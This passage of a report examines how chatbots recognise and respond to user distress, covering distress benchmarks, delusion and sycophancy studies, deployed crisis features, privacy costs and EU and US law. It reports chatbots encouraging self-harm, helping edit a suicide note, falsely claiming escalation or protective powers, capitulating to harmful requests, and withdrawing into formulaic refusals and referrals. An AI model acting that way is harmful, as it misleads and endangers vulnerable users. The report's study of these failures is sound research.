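Some of the omissions may reflect a different view of what the user needs. The researchers showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one that failed a criterion and one that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. For 85 per cent of the weight lost on failed criteria, the model didn't prefer the reply that met the criterion, but could identify it when shown the criterion's wording. In 39 per cent of the cases about resources, the model argued for the omission when explaining its choice. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the clinicians or the models were right. Longer replies can also meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote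 a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across the models, and adjusting for length would move it from first place to seventh.

### Recognition in the reply and in the activations

DistressBench measures recognition from the model's reply, not from its activations. A model could pass with a stock sentence of concern, or fail because it never mentioned distress that its activations clearly encoded. The clinicians agreed least about identification, partly because the criteria did not specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could show recognition indirectly. The 35.3 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often models represent distress internally but fail to act on it.

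Researchers could measure that rate with an open model and the 359 DistressBench conversations that Scale AI is making public. They would train a distress probe on other conversations and confirm that it beats a wording baseline. They would then run the probe on the user's tokens in each DistressBench conversation, let the model reply, and score the reply as usual. Because every DistressBench conversation is a crisis, they would also need matched messages from users who are not in distress, such as a novelist writing a similar scene.

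If the probe detected distress in 95 per cent of both the gap conversations and those with complete help, the failure would occur after the model had recognised the distress. If it detected distress in only 60 per cent of the gap conversations, a weak internal signal could explain part of the gap. Llama 4 Maverick would be a good model to test first, because its replies met only 20.2 per cent of the identification criteria. A strong probe reading would show that the information was available inside the model but not reflected in its reply.

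The researchers would then have to intervene on the distress direction. They could strengthen it while the model reads the message and count how often the reply names a service or asks about safety. They could compare that count with the counts from strengthening a random direction of the same length and a direction for a third person's distress. Weakening the distress direction should make such replies less frequent. They would also have to check the replies to the novelist, because a model that gave everyone a crisis line would score higher on DistressBench without recognising distress any better. Steering has already made Claude reassure a user it treated as afraid, but reassurance is only one part of a protective response.

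### When the user only hints

Researchers can get closer to this comparison without reading activations by asking a model to classify a message and, separately, to answer it. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) did this with 2,044 messages from 12 public collections. GPT-4o-mini labelled 60 per cent of the messages as no crisis and the rest as one of six kinds of crisis. Five models then answered every message three times, giving 30,660 replies, and GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

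Across all messages, including those with no crisis, the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 2.79 per cent for Grok 4 Fast. On messages about self-harm, 17.5 per cent of Grok 4 Fast's replies were harmful, often because they gave instructions after a brief caution. More than a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's replies to suicidal thoughts got middling ratings, many because they followed a formula of apologising, saying the model couldn't provide the help the user needed, and suggesting a professional.

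All five models had trouble with users who asked for information instead of describing how they felt. One user asked whether they could hurt themselves without feeling pain. GPT-4o-mini labelled the message as self-harm, but its reply to the same message was yes, followed by a list of explanations. The labelling prompt told the model to look for a crisis, so the label doesn't show that the model recognised one while replying. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-nano suggests that training can remove many of the worst replies.

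Newer models can still miss hints. In one test from *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), a child signals distress around bedtime without saying what is wrong. The models treated it as a problem with sleep habits. DeepSeek V4 asked what would make the child "feel safe enough to sleep", but no model acknowledged that someone might be harming the child.

### Distress inside a delusion

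A model that responds well to distress alone may not when the distress is part of a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* tested this with 4,200 simulated conversations between six chatbots and 30 invented users based on features of 40 real cases. Each user appeared in two equally distressed versions, one of which was also delusional, believing for example that they had received a spiritual revelation. The distress grew over 16 turns, and in the last four the user expressed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others.

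When the researchers told the models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in at least 93 per cent of those last turns without a delusion and at least 88 per cent with one. But OLMo-3-7B directed users to professional or social support in 37.2 per cent of the turns without a delusion and only 8.3 per cent with one. By contrast, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user was delusional.

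The intervention rates come from conversations without that request, and the request itself may have created some of the recognition. Asking made the four open models less likely to enable harm to users without delusions, but it had no such benefit for users with delusions. Agreement with delusions fell significantly only when the model first assessed whether the user was delusional and then wrote itself a recommendation for how to reply. This method still depended on unreliable assessments, since OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of the delusional turns.

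This suggests that an internal alarm may not be enough if it only flags that the user is distressed. The developer would also have to specify how the chatbot should respond, and a response that is appropriate for distress can be wrong for a delusion.

Real conversations contain similar failures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model coded the messages, and two researchers checked every message it coded as suicidal or violent, confirming 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent.

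After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of cases. The paper's introduction puts the rate at which it encouraged violence at a third, but the results section puts it at 17 per cent. None of these rates apply to ordinary users, because the participants took part because something had gone wrong, but they show that a chatbot can acknowledge a user's feelings without addressing the danger.

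### Replies over weeks

Short tests can't show how a chatbot treats someone who comes back every week. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages into five categories, including distress with an outside cause and internal distress, and replies into seven, including advice, follow-up questions and emotional validation. They estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

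GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. When users expressed internal distress, it was 25 percentage points more likely to do so than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because the data combined many user-made characters. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study, while users donated the others, so differences between the users may explain some of the contrast.

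In the GPT-4.1 study, 110 people talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks. The probability that it asked a follow-up question about internal distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The share of replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by almost 4 points a week, and hardly any of that increase was pushback. DistressBench would give credit for a referral, but Chu and colleagues describe the same trend as gradual disengagement. The replies alone don't show which description is right, because nobody measured whether the users got help elsewhere.

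### What a protective response should be

Models used as judges also agree more about whether there is a crisis than about how well a reply handles it. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models disagreed about the presence of a crisis in only 6.8 per cent of 3,000 items, but their grades for the replies diverged.

Clinicians have reasons to worry about a chatbot that gives a hotline number and ends the discussion, even if that might satisfy a cautious developer. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b. The clients disclosed up to seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message. The therapists then marked which of five elements of good practice each of the 829 replies contained.

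The model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested seeking support, and it named a specific resource in 41 per cent of its replies. But it invited the client to keep talking in only 14 per cent. For a client who disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of such an invitation fell from about 5 per cent in the first message to 0.8 per cent in the seventh. Over the same conversations, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly.

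Judd and colleagues argue that this withdrawal can itself do harm. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they fear being judged may take the withdrawal as rejection and stop seeking help. The researchers base this on studies of stigma and did not measure it in chatbot users. They also cite evidence that asking people about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts, which weakens one reason for changing the subject. Because OLMo-2-32b is fully open, other researchers could look for the cause of the withdrawal in its activations.

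In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues blame such behaviour partly on developers' fear of liability. They propose that chatbots act more like community helpers, such as teachers or religious leaders with some training in spotting a crisis. A chatbot in this role would ask directly about the risk, keep talking before and during a referral, and look for next steps the person can take. It might help them write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. The proposal comes from a position paper and is not backed by a trial, and several of the paper's authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot. Users do seem to want both conversation and referral. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who had used a chatbot in a crisis. According to Kaveladze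 and colleagues, most respondents wanted as much help as possible, including outside resources.

A chatbot can also stay engaged and promise help it can't give. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) tested whether eight models would claim protective abilities they don't have. Llama made such claims in every session of the first phase and never referred the user to a hotline. A user who believes that the chatbot is protecting them has less reason to call anyone.

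### Sympathy and giving in

Warmth can also make a chatbot more likely to go along with a harmful plan. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) gave Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 a short conversation in which the user says the day felt like dying and that people treat them as past their prime at thirty. The user then asks for something that might restore their status: a luxury item, a famous partner, or weight loss through appetite suppressants and surgery.

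Lee coded whether each reply told the user that the purchase or partner wouldn't fix the underlying problem, and whether it helped them pursue the purchase or partner anyway.

| Model | Questioned the solution | Helped to pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

GPT and Grok usually agreed that the world was unkind to the user, said a bag wouldn't change that, and then recommended bags. Lee calls this "adaptive capitulation", because the response uses sympathy for the injustice to justify giving in to the request. The percentages come from 900 sessions, but Lee gave each model only three versions of one conversation, at a setting that minimises random variation, so the evidence is closer to nine observations than to 900. Lee also didn't test whether the recommendations would harm anyone.

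Claude's results raise the autonomy objection. It gave the user no shopping advice and asked an average of four questions per reply, including one about why they spent time with people who made them feel ridiculous. An adult who has had a bad day and wants a handbag may find this condescending. People still have the right to make their own decisions when they are upset, and they often resist or leave if they feel that someone is taking a decision away from them. The evicted tenant might take a crisis script as a suggestion that they can't manage their own money. Most flags for rare crises are likely to be false, so many people who are fine would get the same treatment.

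Defenders of protective responses can reply that distress sometimes distorts a choice that the person may not be able to undo later. But a chatbot can often protect someone without overriding them. It can make the tenant's budget and also ask whether they have somewhere to sleep tonight. Lee similarly proposes that the reply include one small cue that points to another way of seeing the problem, without contesting what the user wants.

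The objection is therefore much stronger against responses that take away an answer, the conversation or users' control over who knows about their distress than against those that add a question or a phone number. Even then it has limits, because refusing to explain a suicide method restricts the user but may prevent permanent harm. Kaveladze and colleagues put great weight on users' agency, but they still want chatbots to recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user pushes back, and they accept tighter limits for young children.

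### What developers have deployed

Developers can respond to a user's distress through the chatbot's reply, by switching to another model, by displaying a banner, or by alerting another person. OpenAI uses all four, and Anthropic describes replies and banners.

| Response | Deployed by | Cost of a false alarm | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own reply | OpenAI, Anthropic | An unnecessary question or number | The model acting on what it recognises |
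| Switching to another model | OpenAI | A change of tone or speed mid-chat | The second model replying better |
| A hotline banner or card | OpenAI, Anthropic | A message to ignore | The user making contact |
| An alert to a trusted contact or parent | OpenAI | Someone close to the user worries needlessly | The contact responding well |

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with advice from mental health experts to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. The head of ChatGPT said that its system for switching between models works one message at a time, in a statement quoted on the blog of software developer Willison (2025). Each switch is temporary, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. OpenAI also uses "safety summaries", short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations.

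According to Anthropic, the helplines in Claude.ai's banner come from a list that the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine maintains, and users can also chat with a trained professional. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes another option, a digital safety plan that users write to help them get through moments when suicidal thoughts return. The plan is closer to the community-helper model than a phone number is, because it gives someone who won't call a stranger something else to do.

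The most intrusive design alerts another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name one person, who must accept the role within a week. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message that gives the general reason but no transcript. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts about acute distress.

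Adults choose their contact in advance and can remove them at any time, which addresses much of the objection about autonomy. But the feature can't help people who never sign up, and those with nobody to name may need help most. An alert could also make things worse if the contact is part of the problem. This risk is greater for teenagers, because their alerts go to their parents rather than to someone they chose.

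There is very little evidence that any of these measures benefits users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update reduced the number of replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent, but this figure doesn't measure how users fared. The trusted-contact announcement cites general evidence that social connection protects against suicide and gives no results for the feature. Common Sense Media praised Claude's crisis resources but still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it can't reliably judge when to inform them, listen or refer them for help.

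Developers could test whether a response benefits users without denying anyone help. They could randomly assign flagged users to one of two reasonable designs, such as a banner alone or a banner with an offer to keep talking while the user contacts a helpline. A few days later, researchers would ask users who consented whether they had reached anyone and how they were feeling. Counting clicks on the banner would be easier, but a person can open a helpline's page and never call.

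## What inferring distress costs in privacy

The sixth premise is that the benefit of inferring a user's distress justifies the loss of privacy. That loss depends mostly on what a company does with the information. Few people would call it an invasion of privacy if a chatbot softened its tone because the evicted tenant seemed desperate, but most would if the company told a payday lender that the tenant was desperate.

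### Six acts with different costs

"Privacy cost" can refer to at least six acts, and a company can do the earlier ones without doing the later ones.

| Act | Example | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers distress | Its activations encode a guess that the tenant is desperate | Nobody, though the reply may change |
| A probe reads the inference | Software outputs a score of 0.71 | Nobody yet |
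| The company stores the score | A database links the score to the tenant's account | Anyone who later gets access |
| Staff see it | A reviewer opens the conversation | A stranger |
| The company passes it on | A relative, the police or a court receives it | Someone who may have power over the tenant |
| The company uses it for something else | The tenant sees an advert for a loan | Perhaps nobody, but the tenant bears the effect |

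*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the kind of information, the social setting, who receives it and on what terms, so the same fact can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. The tenant told a chatbot about the eviction to get a budget. A reply that takes the eviction into account fits those terms, but a loan advert based on the same inference doesn't.

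### Was the information already in the text?

A defender of probes can say that reading activations adds no intrusion, because the tenant typed the message, the company already has it, and the model has to process it to answer. The activations also can't contain more information about the tenant than the text does.

This argument is good for the first two acts, because if software computes a score, uses it to choose a reply and deletes it, nobody knows any more about the tenant than before. It is much weaker for storage. Finding desperate people in a collection of chats requires reading the chats or running a classifier over them, but with stored scores an employee could list every account that scored above 0.7 in the past hour. The company might also keep the scores after deleting the chats, and a thief could copy a small table of scores more easily than years of conversations.

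A company that stores chats already has much of this power, because language models have made ordinary text easy to search too. The objection therefore applies to labels in general, whether they come from activations or from a text classifier. But a probe still adds to the concern, because it takes so little compute that a company could profile every user all the time.

Users also have less control over what a probe detects. The tenant can reread the message and decide that it reveals too much, but can't inspect the model's activations and may not know that asking for a budget suggests despair.

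Stored labels can also be wrong. Because crises are rare, a database of suicide flags could consist mostly of false statements about people's mental health. A reader could spot the mistake in the original conversation but not from the score alone.

Showing the score on the screen can also help the user, since the tenant could then correct an estimate that may already be affecting the replies.

Some chats have already become visible outside their original setting. 404 Media's *Google Is Exposing Peoples’ ChatGPT Secrets* describes nearly 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, some of them sensitive, that Google had indexed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview quoted by Smith (2025) that a lawsuit could also force the company to produce users' most sensitive conversations. He thought they should have the same privacy as conversations with a therapist. A stored distress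 score could be even more damaging in a child custody dispute than the conversations themselves, because it would look like an assessment.

### Which inferences users accept

Monteiro and colleagues asked people about inferences drawn from their own chats. They built a tool that extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and then draws conclusions that go beyond those facts. In their example, a user wants help with a sick-leave note, mentions waking up with a fever again, and says she can still send some work to a client that night. The tool infers that she may feel work pressure while sick, rates this inference at 78 per cent for confidence and 84 per cent for sensitivity, and links it to the messages it came from.

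Eighteen regular ChatGPT users evaluated 215 such inferences about themselves. On average, they were more curious and interested than distressed or concerned, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Either it misrepresented them, or it was accurate but they wanted it hidden or thought the system didn't need it.

These two complaints call for different remedies. If a system wrongly marks a tenant as suicidal, the tenant would want the label corrected or removed. Someone who really is depressed might accept the label as long as nobody else can use it. A button that deletes all inferences would satisfy both, but the second person would lose whatever protection the label provided.

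The participants were generally comfortable with the company behind the chatbot making and using inferences, even if they had described themselves as very concerned about privacy. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and third-party apps having access to them. Some wanted to stop certain inferences from being made, while others wanted to correct them or limit who received them.

This is encouraging for a signal that only shapes the reply, but it is weak evidence about how people would react to a distress alarm. The sample was small and excluded anyone unwilling to hand over their chat history. The researchers' tool inferred everything from interests to relationships, and people who were curious about those inferences might be less relaxed about a label such as "suicidal". The researchers asked about three uses (improving conversations, advertising, and letting other apps take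 actions), none of which involves an employee reading the chat.

### Profiles that leak through behaviour

A company might try to limit the loss of privacy by keeping its profile of the user secret. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that secrecy may not be enough. They studied AI agents that deal with outsiders, such as service providers, on a user's behalf. They use "user model" to mean information that a system retains about a user to guide its decisions, which is broader than the inferences in a language model's activations.

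An outsider who saw only the agent's visible choices could recover some of that hidden information. The researchers' attack scored more than six times as high as the best rival on their benchmarks. It also worked on three commercial-style memory services and a complete personal agent. Defences that altered individual responses still let a substantial amount of information through. Stricter control across a series of requests reduced the leak but made the agent less useful to its owner.

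The study covered personalisation in general, so it doesn't show how easily an outsider could recover a distress label. But if the tenant's agent accepts a high rent from a new landlord too quickly, the landlord may guess that the tenant has nowhere else to go. A developer could reduce this risk by using the distress signal only in conversation with the user and withholding it from the part of the system that writes to other people. The signal could then no longer prompt legitimate urgent requests, such as asking the landlord for an earlier move-in date.

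### The people who read the chats

Many users would find it a larger intrusion for another person to read the conversation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that was assigned to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. A former member, called Sarah in the story, felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

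If a reviewer opens a conversation after the danger has passed, the user loses privacy without gaining protection. A more sensitive alarm could make this worse. At the high-stakes probe's error rates, 800 million weekly users would produce about 8.5 million flags a week. If each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 17,000 full-time reviewers, who would mostly read false alarms. Human review is therefore realistic only if other software first removes most of the false alarms.

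Staff also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. According to leaked documents and real prompts described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contain sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026) reports that there are hundreds of these readers in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. A company could use a distress label to keep vulnerable users' conversations away from contractors. It could also use the label to find those conversations, because examples of real despair are valuable training data.

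Users often can't tell whether anyone is reviewing their chats. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed more than a million words of chats in which ChatGPT had convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks later tried to report the problem, ChatGPT told him that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) lists these among ChatGPT's false promises. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages to Brooks. He told Fortune (2025) that the human safety nets seemed not to have worked as intended.

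OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. In 2025, the company said that it does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to the CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team reviews the conversation and may contact the police if the threat is imminent. Futurism covered the backlash to this policy. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one for every four million weekly users, based on the 2025 user count. OpenAI gave no breakdown, and the number of conversations staff read to find these cases can't be worked out from the total.

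A case in Canada shows the danger of waiting for stronger evidence. In June 2025, OpenAI flagged an account for "furtherance of violent activities", debated whether to alert the police, decided the case fell below its threshold and banned the account. Eight months later, according to UnHerd (2026), the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. However, the people who set the threshold saw only text, which could have been role-play or boasting, and a lower threshold would also have sent the police to many people who were no threat. An unexpected police visit can itself be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

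### Confidentiality and the death of Sophie Rottenberg

The case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29, is a strong argument for alerting someone. Her parents knew that she was struggling. She had left a job in public health and was looking for another, and she complained of poor sleep, anxiety and physical problems (Chatterjee, 2026). But they didn't know that she was confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry, and her human therapist didn't know that she was suicidal. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, learned of the ChatGPT conversation months after the death, when Sophie's best friend asked to see her laptop. It ran to nearly 1,800 pages, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

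Reiley points out that confidentiality has limits for most human therapists. In a passage quoted in RocaNews' *ChatGPT's Therapy Gone Wrong*, she writes that their ethical codes put preventing suicide first, and that suicidal thoughts typically interrupt a session and lead to a checklist and a safety plan. Harry suggested a safety plan and offered resources, but took no steps to find help for Reiley's daughter. According to Giacomazzo, in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother*, it also helped edit her suicide note.

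A better detector would probably have made little difference, because she had stated her suicidal thoughts openly. She needed an adequate response, and perhaps someone to receive an alert. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature did not exist yet, and it would have required her to choose someone in advance, when she had hidden her thoughts from her parents, her therapist and her best friend. An alert without her agreement might have saved her life, or it might have led her to stop confiding in the chatbot, as she had avoided confiding in people who could intervene. Nobody can tell from one case which would have happened.

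Altman's comparison with therapy supports both sides of this conflict. If chats deserve a therapist's confidentiality, they should be hard for courts and advertisers to obtain. But a therapist's confidentiality comes with training, professional discipline and a duty to act in some emergencies, and chatbot companies currently must decide for themselves how much of that to adopt. Giacomazzo reports that Altman has since said even experts are unsure how a chatbot should handle these crises.

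Reiley has also asked OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Access could help researchers test an alarm, but it would expose people who never consented, including friends and relatives mentioned in the chats. A possible compromise is to let users decide in advance, as organ donors do, and have researchers study the chats on the company's computers without taking copies.

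### Using distress against the user

A signal that can be used to find people who need help can also be used to find people who are easy to exploit. The tenant with $640 until payday may be more likely than usual to accept an expensive loan, and someone who has just lost a partner may pay for a companion chatbot they would otherwise ignore. An advertiser that knows only that a user is often lonely can already target that user, but one with access to a live score can wait until the user feels worst.

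ChatGPT's move into advertising has made this concern more concrete. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over the change, wrote in an essay that Gizmodo covered in February 2026 that users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She objected more to using that archive to target adverts than to the adverts themselves. A 2025 survey cited by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that 42 per cent of young Americans talked to chatbots about their feelings and 81 per cent received adverts while using them. If both figures refer to the same group, at least 23 per cent did both. The survey doesn't show that the adverts were related to their feelings, and no developer is known to target adverts with a distress probe.

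A company can profit from users' low moods without storing a label or even running a probe. If it trains a model to bring users back, the model may learn to keep lonely people talking, using its own inference about who is lonely. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes a 2025 change to ChatGPT that increased usage but put some users at risk. At the time, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. A rule against storing or selling distress scores would not prevent this kind of harm.

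Probes could help auditors test whether a model exploits users' distress. Auditors could use the direction a probe finds for distress to steer the model towards treating the user as distressed while it answers ordinary shopping questions, then count how often it suggests expensive products, loans or a longer chat. They would need to repeat the test with a random direction as a control. They would also need to compare the model's unsteered replies to matched messages from distressed and calm users, to check whether the same behaviour occurs without steering.

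### What people might stop telling a chatbot

People may stop disclosing distress if they expect it to be recorded, reviewed or reported to a relative. Tech Policy Press argues more generally that people behave differently if they think an AI system is observing them, though it offers no measurements. Many people could be affected. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that OpenAI engineers had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the company's roughly 800 million users, or 40 to 80 million people, relied on ChatGPT for mental health support.

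Some of them may use the chatbot as a first step towards seeking human support. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* describes survivors who seem to have done this. Survivors who fear that a report will reach their abuser, or that the police won't believe them, have good reason to want control over who finds out.

A simple calculation shows how deterrence could cancel the benefit of alerts. Let *h* be the share of people who reach human help after telling a chatbot without alerts, *a* the share who do so with alerts, and *d* the share whom the alerts deter from telling it at all. If the deterred people get no help elsewhere, alerts bring more people to help only when

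(1 − d) × a > h, or d < 1 − h/a

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people would tell a chatbot about their distress if it sent no alerts, and 200 of them (*h* = 0.2) would reach help. If alerts raise the rate to 0.3 but deter 20 per cent of people from telling it, 240 reach help. If they deter 40 per cent, only 180 do. Alerts reduce the number who reach help if they deter more than a third of people. The formula counts everyone equally, although the people most determined to avoid intervention may also be those at greatest risk.

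No study appears to have measured *d* for a distress alarm. A company could estimate it by assigning new users to one of two systems, such as a banner alone or a banner with optional contacts, and accurately describing that system to them. It could then compare how often the two groups disclosed suicidal thoughts. It would have to count the disclosures without keeping the conversations, or the study would create the kind of records that might deter people.

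### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so a distress score linked to an account is personal data even if it is wrong. Article 9 gives extra protection to health data, including mental health data, whether or not it comes from a doctor. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this extra protection also covers information from which a sensitive fact can be deduced (C-184/20). In 2024, it treated customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the medicines might have been for someone else (C-21/23).

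By that reasoning, the label "high suicide risk" would almost certainly count as health data, even though it is inferred. It is less clear whether "stressed" would, because worry about rent, for example, is not a medical condition.

Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. The most obvious one for a chatbot company is the user's explicit consent. Another allows processing to protect a person's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and many people in distress can still consent. A company could also rely on a law permitting the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, where one exists.

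The GDPR's other rules matter more once a company stores a score. Article 5 restricts uses incompatible with the original purpose and requires companies to keep data accurate and delete it when they no longer need it. A company that collected scores to prevent suicide could not simply reuse them for advertising. Users can ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected, and companies must tell people how they use the data. Constantin notes a 2025 Court of Justice ruling that places this duty on the company that collects the data.

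Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that exploited the tenant's destitution to push them into a ruinous loan might break this rule. Exploiting a wealthy widower's grief might not fall under any of the listed grounds, though a separate ban on manipulative techniques could cover it.

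Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that the related ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools does not cover analysing emotion in written text. A probe that reads typed messages is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act, while one that detects fear from the sound of a user's voice probably is. The same chatbot could face different rules when the tenant switches from typing to speaking, even though the inference and its consequences are the same.

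### State laws that require detection

California and New York require some chatbot operators to respond to signs of suicide risk. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by whether a system can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

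From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. The reports must not include users' personal information. This is a useful model for oversight because a regulator can count referrals without learning who received them. However, the count alone won't show how many users the system missed or wrongly flagged.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of "AI companions" to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. It covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Its definition of emotion recognition explicitly includes text, unlike the one in the EU's AI Act, but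 the law uses that definition to describe companion systems and doesn't restrict the analysis of text.

Both laws refer to what a user *expresses*. Neither requires an operator to infer hidden distress, read a model's activations, keep a record on each user or alert a third party. An operator can provide the required referral within the conversation. California's general privacy law treats inferences about a person's "psychological trends" as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile, so larger companies that store such inferences have further duties.

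### Designs and what they give up

A company can choose a design that matches the purpose of the signal. The table assumes that each design detects distress equally well.

| Design | What others could learn | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Signal used for one reply, then discarded | Nothing beyond the conversation itself | Warning signs that build up over weeks, and any human contact the user doesn't make |
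| Signal visible to the user | Whatever someone sees on the user's screen | Help for users who hide the display or learn to avoid a high score |
| Contact chosen in advance | One person learns of a serious concern | Users who never choose anyone |
| Stored flags | Staff, courts or thieves may see a history | Little detection, but people who fear a record may say less |
| Human review | A stranger reads the conversation | Speed, and users who avoid the chatbot because of it |

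The first design intrudes least on privacy and is enough for most of the responses that are easiest to defend, such as a gentler tone, a direct question about safety or a helpline number. For a user who mentions suicide once and clearly, discarding the score may lose very little. The design would do worse for the lonely user whose dependence on a chatbot grows over months. Discarding the score doesn't delete the chat, so a company that uses this design but keeps all conversations removes only the privacy risk that the score added.

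A system could show the signal to the user, as TalkTuner's dashboard does with its estimates, which its users mostly wanted to see. Distress is more sensitive than age or education, though. Someone who has just lost their home may not want to see their despair rated, and a wrong estimate could be hurtful. Asking "It sounds as if this might be about more than the budget. Is that right?" would reveal the inference and let the user correct it without presenting it as a measurement. On a shared device, a violent partner might still see the question or a helpline banner, but a button that quickly clears the screen would reduce that risk.

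Alerts to a contact the user has chosen pass on more information, but only to that person. Parental alerts can fail in an emergency, as Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, so a teenager could have less privacy without being any safer.

A company sometimes has to store information to notice a pattern, but it doesn't have to keep a permanent score. It could save a short note, such as "mentioned having nowhere to sleep", let the user read and delete it, and erase it automatically after 30 days. It could keep these notes on the user's own device, or at least in a system that the advertising and sales teams can't search. The notes would still influence replies, so an agent's behaviour could still reveal them. Bot Mutiny describes OpenAI's planned limits on violent content, which also rely on warning signs from recent chats. Users would need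 to know how far back those chats can go and how to get a mistaken warning removed.

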